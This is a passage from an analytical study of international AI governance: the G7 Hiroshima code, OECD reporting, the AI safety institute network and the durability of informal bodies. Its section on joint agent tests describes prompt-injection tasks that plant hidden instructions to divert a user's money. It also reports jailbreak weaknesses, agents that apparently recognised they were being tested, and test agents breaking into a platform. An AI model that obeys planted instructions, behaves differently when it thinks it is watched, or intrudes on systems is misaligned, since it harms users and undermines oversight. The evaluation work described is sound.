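Under the code, a company should test an advanced system for risks before releasing it, watch for misuse afterwards, publish the system's limitations, protect the model from theft and help users recognize AI-generated content. The December framework combined the principles and the code with an OECD study of generative AI and plans for joint projects.

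Five months is fast by treaty standards. The Council of Europe began work on an AI convention before the Hiroshima summit and opened it for signature only in September 2024. The efficiency theory explains the difference fairly well. In the G7, only a few governments had to agree, no parliament had to approve the result, and the governments gave up almost no freedom because the duties fell on companies.

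They also saved time by leaving hard questions open. Rapson (2024) points out in *The G7's Response to AI Governance* that companies are supposed to have security controls, but the framework does not specify which ones. She also finds no specific commitment to fund safety research or security. In her view, the framework's most concrete parts are public reporting and the labelling of AI-generated content.

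The code initially had no procedure for checking whether companies followed it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 worked with the OECD on a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organizations describe how they apply the code. The OECD opened the questionnaire in February 2025, and the first reports appeared nearly 18 months after the code.

This delay matters for the comparison between informal deals and treaties. In the earlier hypothetical example, an informal deal began to produce benefits after 6 months, and a treaty overtook it if the terms stayed useful for more than 66 months. If the informal deal produces nothing until the first reports appear in month 23, and the other assumptions stay the same, the two are equal when:

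0.4 × (H − 23) = 0.8 × (H − 36)

H = 49

The threshold falls by 17 months, so the informal deal looks considerably better when counting from the date of the text than from the date of the first reports. Neither date is clearly right. Some companies may have changed their practices as soon as the code appeared, and a treaty would also need time to set up reporting after it entered into force.

### What companies report

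An organization that wants to take part fills in the questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. As Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, explain, the questions cover the code's 11 actions under seven themes:

1. risk identification and evaluation
2. risk management and information security
3. transparency reporting
4. organizational governance and incident management
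5. content authentication and provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of content came from
6. research and investment
7. advancing human and global interests

The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026, partly because more companies were building AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. Several questions in version 2.0 combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count the organizations that report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The OECD also simplified the form for smaller firms and opened it to organizations that use or adapt AI systems built by others.

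The revision is good evidence of flexibility, because the OECD updated the questionnaire 15 months after opening it and the G7 did not have to renegotiate the code. But this flexibility depended on staff who could redesign the questionnaire and help organizations fill it in.

Neither the OECD nor the G7 governments inspect a company's records or test its systems to check whether its report is accurate, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty. Two companies could both tick a box for outside testing even if one gave independent specialists three months with a model and the other gave a consultant an afternoon. The free-text answers may reveal the difference, but only if both companies describe their testing honestly.

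A company that publishes a false answer takes some risk, because journalists, customers and former employees can compare the report with what they know, and consumer-protection law in several countries covers deceptive public claims. Companies are therefore more likely to give vague or selective answers than false ones.

A company that wants to learn how others test their systems has little reason to distort its own report, so voluntary reporting can work without inspectors. That would change if governments relied on the reports to limit a dangerous practice.

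### Who takes part

Participation has grown from a small base. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 19 organizations took part in the first round and 31 in version 2.0.

| Period | Reports | Japanese organizations |
|---|---|---|
| First round, April 2025 | 19 | 7 |
| All of 2025 | 25 | – |
| Version 2.0, June to September 2026 | 31 | 7 |

The number of organizations from outside Japan doubled from 12 in the first round to 24 in version 2.0. Some of that growth may come from the wider eligibility and the simpler form, in which case it is weak evidence about the companies that build the most capable systems. The count is not final, because organizations can submit reports at any time. The OECD will use reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

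Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in the first round, but Meta and xAI did not, nor did any Chinese developer. A voluntary scheme can easily miss the companies that governments most want to know about, since a developer with weak safety practices gains little by describing them in public.

*Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, a Tunisie Focus article relaying Le Monde, gives a much larger figure. It reports that 56 new companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon, joined the Hiroshima Process when G7 ministers met in Paris in May 2026. Google and OpenAI had already submitted reports the year before, so the figure probably counts companies that promised to take part in version 2.0. Only 31 reports had been filed by September, so at least 25 of the 56 companies had not yet submitted one.

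The OECD analysed the 2025 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* It found that large technology firms generally had more advanced practices than smaller organizations, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Tools for showing the origin of AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still uncommon outside some of the large firms. The findings are based on participants' own accounts and can't be used to establish what is normal in the industry, because reporting was voluntary.

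### A wider circle of governments

In May 2024, Japan also launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which lets governments outside the G7 associate themselves with the process. The group started with 49 members and had 69 countries and the European Union by August 2026, according to 春夏冬. It held its second in-person meeting in March 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026), and an action plan followed the same month. A separate Partners' Community had 52 companies and other organizations in October 2026.

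The Friends Group is now larger than GPAI, but it is much easier to join. A government can join by endorsing the spirit of the Hiroshima Process, and members have no vote on what the G7 adopts. The growth in membership is therefore weak evidence of commitment.

The group may still have some practical value. Japan can use it to promote the code in countries that have no AI rules of their own, and companies might prefer one well-known questionnaire to dozens of national ones. But as 春夏冬 observes, recruiting more governments does not by itself lead more organizations to report. Japan founded the process and promotes it more than any other government does, yet the number of Japanese participants, seven, did not rise between the first round and version 2.0.

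### What each presidency did with it

The presidency passes to a different government every January, and AI governance has moved up and down the G7 agenda with it. In 2025 Canada concentrated on the economic benefits of AI. Leaders meeting at Kananaskis issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" and largely left governance aside. *G7 France*, a book prepared for the 2026 summit, lists initiatives Canada started, including a G7 AI Network to spread the use of AI in the public sector and a roadmap for small and medium-sized firms.

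Ministers kept to the same subject that December in Montréal. In their declaration on industry, digital policy and technology (G7, 2025), they described their priorities as economic competitiveness and prosperity. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) sets out how governments and business associations could help small firms adopt AI.

Work on risk continued at lower levels. In an October 2025 statement on AI, the G7's Cyber Expert Group encouraged governments to monitor new systems and deal early with the cybersecurity risks they create (G7 CEG, 2025). The group's members are cybersecurity specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. The OECD also kept collecting reports throughout Canada's presidency.

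The Hiroshima Process survived a year in which leaders paid it little attention, mainly because permanent staff and a network of specialists already had work assigned to them. The G7's reporting framework kept its host when the agenda changed, whereas GPAI lost its independence when its hosting agreement ran out.

France, which took over the G7 presidency in 2026, put AI security first on the digital ministers' agenda. At their meeting in Paris on 29 May, the ministers praised the revised reporting framework and promised to start discussions on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They adopted a joint declaration, but Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that American reservations made its passage on the sustainability of data centres less ambitious.

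The Evian summit in June tested how quickly the G7 could respond to a new dispute. The week before, Trump had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the order prompted talks on a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, for instance to defend against cyberattacks. Emmanuel Macron led the talks and met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

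Leaders could take up the problem within days. But Washington controlled access, so the other governments could only ask for it, an example of what Stone calls structural power. The summit produced a discussion and a joint statement in which leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI. The leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

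### The high-level group

After Evian, France tried to make G7 cooperation on AI safety more permanent. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level working group. According to *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (UA.News, 2026), which relays a report in Politico Europe, the group would have tested the most advanced models and shared information about risks and incidents. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a larger aim after speaking to his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said they had discussed setting up an international organization on AI safety, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026).

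The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France published the result as a chair's statement. The Japanese government released a provisional translation, which 春夏冬 describes in detail. France divided the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones) into two kinds. The first comes from cybersecurity weaknesses and from unintended behaviour that could end in a loss of human control. The second comes from people misusing the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed how developers could address these risks at every stage, including before release.

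France also recorded that G7 members needed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. It was much more cautious about how they would do so. Members had been able to consider several possible measures, including a high-level group.

France had a practical argument for the group. Four separate G7 channels already deal with AI security:

- a working group on digital policy and technology
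- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group, which belongs to the finance ministers' track
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track

If an AI system caused serious damage, officials in each of the four channels would have to find out what the others knew, and a high-level group could connect them. For the technical work, France proposed relying on existing bodies, including the network of AI safety institutes, international standards organizations, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Even in the ambitious version of the plan, the group would be informal and would get most of its expertise from these bodies.

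The meeting was less conclusive than the first reports suggested. Jiji Press wrote on 21 October that the G7 countries had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" on AI safety. About two weeks later, Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official told Politico that the French proposal was too vague and would create unnecessary bureaucracy, and pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a domestic initiative, as the American approach.

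The chair's statement let the United States withhold its endorsement of the group and avoid a public quarrel at the meeting. Outsiders learned of the refusal only because a minister had to answer questions in her parliament.

### Why the United States refused

Domestic ratification can't explain the refusal, because a working group created without a treaty would not have needed a Senate vote. The efficiency theory explains it only slightly better. The White House did complain about bureaucracy, which is a transaction cost, but a committee of officials from eight governments and institutions costs very little compared with what the United States already spends on AI security. The danger had also become more obvious since 2023. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

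The power explanation fits better. The United States supported a G7 code for companies in 2023 but, under a different administration, refused to join a G7 group on testing in 2026. Because the G7 decides by consensus, the group did not go ahead. American companies build most of the models the group would have tested, so the other six governments had good reason not to form it alone.

The United States was still signing other G7 texts. Foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued a joint G7 declaration. The United States was therefore probably objecting to the AI proposal itself rather than to the forum. The objection may also be temporary, because the American reply was to wait, and France wants to resume the talks in December.

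France has little time left because the United States, which turned the proposal down, takes over the presidency and control of the agenda in 2027. If the December talks fail, Washington could drop the subject, much as Canada did in 2025, or revive it on its own terms.

Macron meanwhile took part of the plan outside the G7. On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported a call for independent assessments and better reporting of incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. France gave no timetable and announced no penalties. The episode illustrates how easily governments can move between informal forums when one is blocked. American companies signed the call although their own government had declined to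 join the G7 group. But the call is much less than France wanted from the G7, and it doesn't require the signatories to meet again to discuss it.

### Did companies change what they do?

Some companies now publish answers to the same questions in the same place, which is the clearest effect the process has had on them. Before 2025, comparing how two developers tested their systems meant searching through documents that each company had organized in its own way. This improvement probably would not have happened in this form without the G7 and the OECD.

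There is much less evidence that companies develop AI differently because of the code. Several leading developers had made similar voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023, three months before the code appeared. Since August 2025 the European Union has also had binding rules for companies that offer general-purpose models there. A company that tests its models carefully may be keeping those promises, following the EU rules, protecting its reputation or applying the Hiroshima code, and the questionnaire can't separate these motives.

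The OECD has no matching reports from before the G7 published the code in October 2023, so researchers cannot use the framework to measure what changed after publication. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make later changes easier to measure. But if 10 of the 31 organizations reported using watermarks in 2026 and 20 of the same 31 did so in 2028, researchers would still need to compare them with similar companies that did not take part. If those companies had adopted watermarks just as quickly, the code would be an unlikely cause of the increase.

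The evidence would be better if companies had adopted a particular practice soon after seeing it in another participant's report. Peer learning is one of the framework's stated aims, and internal records or interviews could show whether it happens.

### Governments and their compliance scores

In one of the G7's more concrete steps on AI, finance ministers and central bank governors agreed at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok to hold exercises that simulate AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial sector. According to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*, they plan to use the results to update response manuals and may include private banks in some exercises. A few months earlier, at Evian, G7 leaders had asked finance officials to assess AI's effect on financial stability, but warnings from the IMF and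 central banks also prompted the decision, and it came through the finance track. The decision is therefore better evidence that the G7 can coordinate on AI than that the Hiroshima code works.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, where Rapson wrote her comment, measures more generally whether members keep their promises. After each summit its researchers select some of the leaders' commitments and follow what every member does until the next one. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. The average becomes a percentage:

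Compliance = 50 × (average score + 1)

For example, if six of the eight members (the seven countries and the European Union) comply fully with a commitment and two comply partly, the average is 0.75 and the compliance score is 87.5 percent. If all eight comply partly, the score is 50 percent.

These scores are useful for comparing members on the same commitment. If one government's score on AI fell sharply after an election while the others' stayed the same, that would suggest a change of policy. The scores can also show whether governments take AI commitments less seriously than those on trade or health, provided the commitments are about equally demanding.

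That condition rarely holds. In May 2026 the digital ministers promised to begin discussions on comparing methods of risk assessment. The Research Group mostly tracks leaders' promises rather than ministers', but the same problem would arise with either. Members could get the top score by attending a few meetings, even if they agreed on nothing. If they had promised to create a working group on testing and failed, they would have received a low score despite attempting more. Governments can therefore score highly by keeping either a serious promise or an easy one.

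A score also can't show that the G7 caused a government's actions. If G7 leaders promised to strengthen AI safety, researchers could count the European Union's enforcement of its AI law as compliance, even though European legislators adopted the law through their own procedure and the EU would have enforced it anyway. To estimate the promise's effect, researchers would need to know what the same government would have done without it.

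The scores have a more basic limitation for the Hiroshima code, because its 11 actions are for companies and the Research Group scores governments. A government can comply fully by promoting the reporting framework, even if a developer on its territory ignores the code. All eight members could therefore score 100 percent without any company changing how it tests a model.

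## Cooperation between national agencies: the AI safety institute network

Companies that report under the Hiroshima code describe their own safety tests, so a government that wants to check those descriptions has to be able to test AI models itself. Several governments have set up agencies for this testing, starting with Britain in 2023. The agencies of nine countries and the European Union work together in a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When France tried to expand the G7's work on AI safety in October 2026, it planned to rely on this network for some of the technical work.

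### Leaders started it, but agencies run it

The network has no treaty. It grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Neither the statement nor the meeting created legal duties.

The members have not announced a secretariat or a common budget either. Their own staff do the testing and drafting, and each member presumably pays for its own work. Singapore and Britain have led most of the joint tests, which would probably stop if those two lost interest.

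Membership is harder to classify. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Although most members are states, as in an informal intergovernmental organization, the people who do the work are mostly specialists from agencies such as France's national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) and the EU's AI Office. They can agree on a testing method but can't commit their governments to a policy, so the group is a transgovernmental network by Vabulas and Snidal's rule about seniority.

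Leaders set the aim in Seoul and left the agencies to carry it out, the division of labour that Manulak and Snidal describe. They also observe that departments in such arrangements bypass foreign ministries and deal directly with their counterparts abroad, as the institutes do when they test models together.

Roger's theory about independent agencies fits the network less well, because the institutes have little autonomy to protect. Political leaders created them and can change their names and tasks, as the Trump administration did with the US institute.

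### What theories of networks predict

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made an influential case for transgovernmental networks in 2004. In a 2007 paper, the political scientist Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarizes the claim by Slaughter and others that these networks are faster, cheaper and more flexible than treaty organizations. But she points out that networks are common in some regions and policy areas, while treaty organizations still dominate others. If networks were simply better, states would use them everywhere, so she looks for the conditions under which states prefer them.

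On Slaughter's account, the AI institutes should have been able to start quickly, spend little and adapt as the technology changed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's objection suggests that they would cover only part of the subject and part of the world. The efficiency theory suggests that members would share testing methods more readily than control over access to models or their release.

The network has a mixed record on speed. The agencies first met six months after the Seoul statement, and by then they had already finished a pilot test. They took another 20 months to complete their first guidance document, whereas the G7 governments wrote their code of conduct in five months. The guidance is more technical than the code, but the comparison still suggests that a network of specialists is not always faster than a group of leaders.

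The members changed the network's direction easily because no parliament had to approve the changes. They met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members published eight points of agreement and five unresolved questions in February 2026. They met again in Seoul that July, alongside another research conference, as they completed the guidance.

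### Three joint tests

The institutes carried out three joint testing exercises before the renaming. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each institute did in them and found no later published exercise.

| Exercise | Leading institutes | Models tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of three tests |
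| Multilingual and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (multilingual), Britain (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the multilingual part | 10 in the multilingual part |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leak part | 9 in the fraud and data-leak part |

In the pilot, the American institute tested the model's ability and found that it answered questions much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The next exercise examined whether a model's safeguards also depend on the language of the request.

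*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes did this. They took English prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and copyright from public test sets and translated them into nine other languages. Native speakers checked the translations, more than 6,000 in all. Singapore then ran the prompts on its testing platform, Moonshot. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable. Human annotators at the institutes also judged the responses in their own languages, and their judgment counted when it differed from the model's.

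On average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

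Local knowledge also exposed faults in the test. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the responses by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to make a model violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. An agency working alone could easily have counted a lawful answer as a failure.

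### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents equipped with tools such as email. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that in the part on fraud and data leaks each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. There were three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
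- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
- The user's request is harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages when one contains a password. The agent passes if it finishes safely or asks for clarification.

The agents did much worse than the models in the multilingual exercise.

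| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of acceptable or safe results, for each of two models | 85.1 and 73.7 percent | About 46 and 23 percent |
| Disagreement between AI judges and humans, by language | Up to 18.9 percent | 15 to 41 percent |

The figures are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and languages differed. The pass rate in the agent exercise also measures both competence and safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and it could fail a vague one because it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent could therefore have passed more often without being more cautious.

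The sample was small too. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 40 percent would have this margin of error at the usual 95 percent level:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156) = 0.077

This margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages mean little. Larger gaps may still come from faulty translation. The institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code, and some tools stopped working because a name had changed in the task but not in the tool.

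Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One agent invented a false identity for a social security application while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. At least seven such cases occurred in English across the two agents. An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it, so realistic tools make the results more valid.

The exercise was most useful for what it showed about AI judges, which institutes use because human annotation is slow. The judges were usually more lenient than people. Suppose humans pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks and an AI judge disagrees with them on 30. If the judge passes all 30 of those tasks, the agent's score rises to 70 percent. If it wrongly passes 15 tasks and wrongly fails 15 others, the score stays at 40 percent and the mistakes don't show. An evaluator has to check some of the results by hand to tell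 which has happened.

### Who ran the models

The institutes shared the work unequally. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the agent exercise, France tried a different model and a different prompt for the AI judge, South Korea varied the size and settings of the models, and Australia and the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests.

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, has any recorded model runs in the exercises. The records don't show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

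This division of work saves money because ten agencies do not each need a testing platform. But an institute that only translates and annotates can't easily repeat a test or start one of its own. The AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could report the problem with Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the network.

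Formal equality in the network is therefore a poor indicator of influence. A treaty could have guaranteed Kenya a vote on what to test, but Kenya would still have needed computing power to run the tests itself.

### What the guidance recommends

The network, which abbreviates its new name to NAAIMES, wrote its first guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning people outside the developer who test a model for a business or government. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It recommends roughly these steps:

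1. Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
2. Choose a suitable set of questions. If all the leading models score close to the maximum, the set can no longer distinguish between them. If a model saw the questions in training, its score may be too high.
3. Use the same scoring rules for every model. Allow different prompts if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do.
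4. Compare the automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample.
5. Record each change to the test and how it affected the results.

The advice on prompts matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model does badly only because the evaluator phrased the request poorly, it will look safer than it is. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "capability elicitation".

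The advice on human checks matches what the institutes had learned from their joint tests. The guidance otherwise covers less than the exercises did. It leaves out tests of safeguards, which were the subject of the multilingual exercise, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful.

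The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. They plan to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Individual members have also taken up some of the questions left open in February. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, France about what to test first when money is short, and Canada about what evaluators should publish. This is an easy way to make progress, because each institute can publish its own view without asking the others to adopt it.

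### The American member changes its name twice

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. Much of the institute's agenda came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements were not legally binding.

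Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told the center to guard against foreign regulation that the department considered an unnecessary burden on American technology. In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

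The center still works on dangerous uses of AI. It has worked with the company Scale AI to develop a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose chemistry, and the questions remain private so that developers can't train their models on them. Scale reports that models often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

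The US role in the network's joint tests shrank over the same period. The US institute helped lead the pilot in 2024. The only US contribution Adan and colleagues could find to the February 2025 exercise was to the cybersecurity analysis, and the evidence for it was weak. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise in July.

The change of administration seems to have mattered more than the change of name, because the decline had begun by February and the renaming came in June. But there is no public explanation for the American absence, and a shortage of staff or a preference for other work could also account for it.

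The United States did not leave the network, however. NIST published the results of the San Diego discussions on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network based its 2026 guidance largely on an earlier NIST document, so the Americans influenced the text even though they had stopped running tests with the other members. The second renaming is too recent to have had a visible effect.

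### Why the network dropped "safety"

The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasized the removal of "safety", while the members described the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

One interpretation is that the members changed the network's name to keep the United States in it. The US administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute and might have found it awkward to belong to an international group that kept the word. If the United States had left, the network would have lost the country where most of the leading developers are based. Changing the name was a much smaller sacrifice, and the members could do it at one meeting.

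This interpretation has two problems. The United States had stayed in the network for almost a year under Trump while the network still had its old name, so it's not clear that it would have left. The United States was also not the only member that had moved away from the word "safety", since Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The other interpretation is that the network lost its original purpose. The strongest evidence is the change in its output. In its first year, the network tested whether models would help with crime and whether agents would leak private information. Since the renaming, it has published a list of agreed principles and a guide to automated testing that leaves out safeguards.

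But the network was already focused on measurement before its name changed. Seah and colleagues say in their report on the agent exercise that the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to rate the safety of particular models. The multilingual exercise had a similar aim. Better methods also serve safety, because a poor test can miss a dangerous capability.

Adaptation probably explains the name better, but confirming this would require records of the San Diego discussions. The members' gains are less clear. They kept the United States in the network and could build on its technical guidance, but they have not published another joint test, with or without the United States. The change of name will have done them little harm if they now produce guidance on testing agents and safeguards, but the fear that the network has lost its purpose will look more justified if they avoid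 those subjects.

### What members did not give up

States give up very little sovereignty by joining. Members did not have to grant one another access to models, publish a dangerous result or change their laws. Anyone could download the models that the network named in its exercises. The multilingual report also anonymizes the scores of its two models, so neither developer could be embarrassed.

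Members would find it harder to share more sensitive work. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible in *What information should AI evaluators share?* But the UK AI Security Institute reports that Canada would still withhold test data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards or cyberattacks. Such data could help an attacker, and publishing it would make the tests easier to cheat. A government might also want to keep secret what it had learned about a rival's technology.

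The members have very different powers at home. The EU's AI Office can enforce binding rules on developers, while the British institute has mostly relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing. In 2026 it learned that another member's government could interfere with this arrangement.

The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The administration reversed the policy in October, after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

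Both countries belonged to the network throughout, but membership gave Britain no right to see the models. Ministers settled the matter rather than the two agencies. The episode supports the prediction that governments would cooperate on methods but keep control over access. It also shows a limit of Slaughter's account, since specialists can work together directly only while their political leaders allow it.

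The network can't compel a developer to submit a model for testing, and it can't stop a release. If a joint test found that a model could help people build a weapon, each member would decide for itself whether to act, and some would lack the legal power to do so. The network's guidance could gain more force if a member wrote it into national rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

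Some researchers want an organization with much more authority than the network. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee standards for containing advanced AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents. The network's specialists could help write such standards, but its members have not given it the authority to enforce them or demand incident reports.

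Finlay (2026), who leads the non-profit Partnership on AI, regards the network as one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* proposes a smaller change, which is to link the institutes to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries could influence what the institutes measure and how. That would address the narrow membership but not the problem of access, because the panel has no power over developers either.

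## How long informal bodies last, compared with treaty bodies

The safety institute network could end without anyone deciding to end it if its members simply stopped arranging meetings, whereas the members of a treaty organization would have to give notice, dismiss its staff and settle its accounts. Even so, the evidence that treaty organizations last longer is weak.

### What holds a treaty organization together

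According to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a state normally leaves a treaty organization by notifying the secretariat, waiting for a set period and receiving an acknowledgement. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave with the consent of all parties, or after a fundamental change in the circumstances on which it based its consent. A waiting period gives the other members time to negotiate, which can matter because powerful countries have long used withdrawal, or the threat of it, according to Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*.

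The notice period for leaving a treaty is often short compared with a term of office. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change requires one year's notice and bars withdrawal during a state's first three years as a party (Opinio Juris, *Sixty-Six at Once*, 2026). A new US president can therefore complete a withdrawal within one term.

An organization's staff may do more to keep it alive than its exit clause does. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, describe how officials can look for compromises that keep governments interested, or defend their own jobs and pensions. Staff who have finished their original task may also find a new one. They keep the archive and know the procedures, so members who closed the organization and later changed their minds would have to rebuild that knowledge.

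A regular budget also helps a body last, because payments continue until someone decides to stop them. GPAI's members, by contrast, had to renew their contributions every year.

The cost of rebuilding an organization protects it only if its members would want a replacement. Debre and Dijkstra point out that if members no longer want the work done at all, whatever they spent on founding the organization is a sunk cost.

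The opposite argument is that a body that costs almost nothing is seldom worth closing. It has no staff to dismiss, and a minister who loses interest can send a deputy. Members can also give it a new task without amending a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal give the example of the Weimar Triangle, which Germany, France and Poland set up in 1991 to help with political reconciliation. Ten years later they were using it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. Relations within the group cooled after Poland's 2015 election, but nobody abolished it, and in 2018 Angela Merkel tried to revive it to discuss energy, Russia and refugees.

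### Existing, working and keeping the same purpose

An organization can exist for decades without doing much. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organization, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012. A dataset that records only whether an organization exists would count the union as existing throughout that period, with no sign that it had stopped meeting.

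Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured whether international economic organizations since 1950 were active, as well as whether they existed. She classed an organization as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress on its mandate. "Zombies" kept their offices open and operated semi-regularly, but made little progress. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. In her account, organizations stay alive if they can attract good staff and let them work with some independence.

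An active organization may also have changed its purpose. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States in 1975 to integrate their economies. It achieved little on trade. In 1990 it moved into security and built what Gray says is widely regarded as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system, so its founders might judge the organization either a failure or a success.

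Progress against a mandate is hard to judge because some mandates are far more ambitious than others. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray instead compares an organization's current meetings and activities with its past ones. Activity is easier to observe, but an organization that never did much would look healthy as long as it did no less than before.

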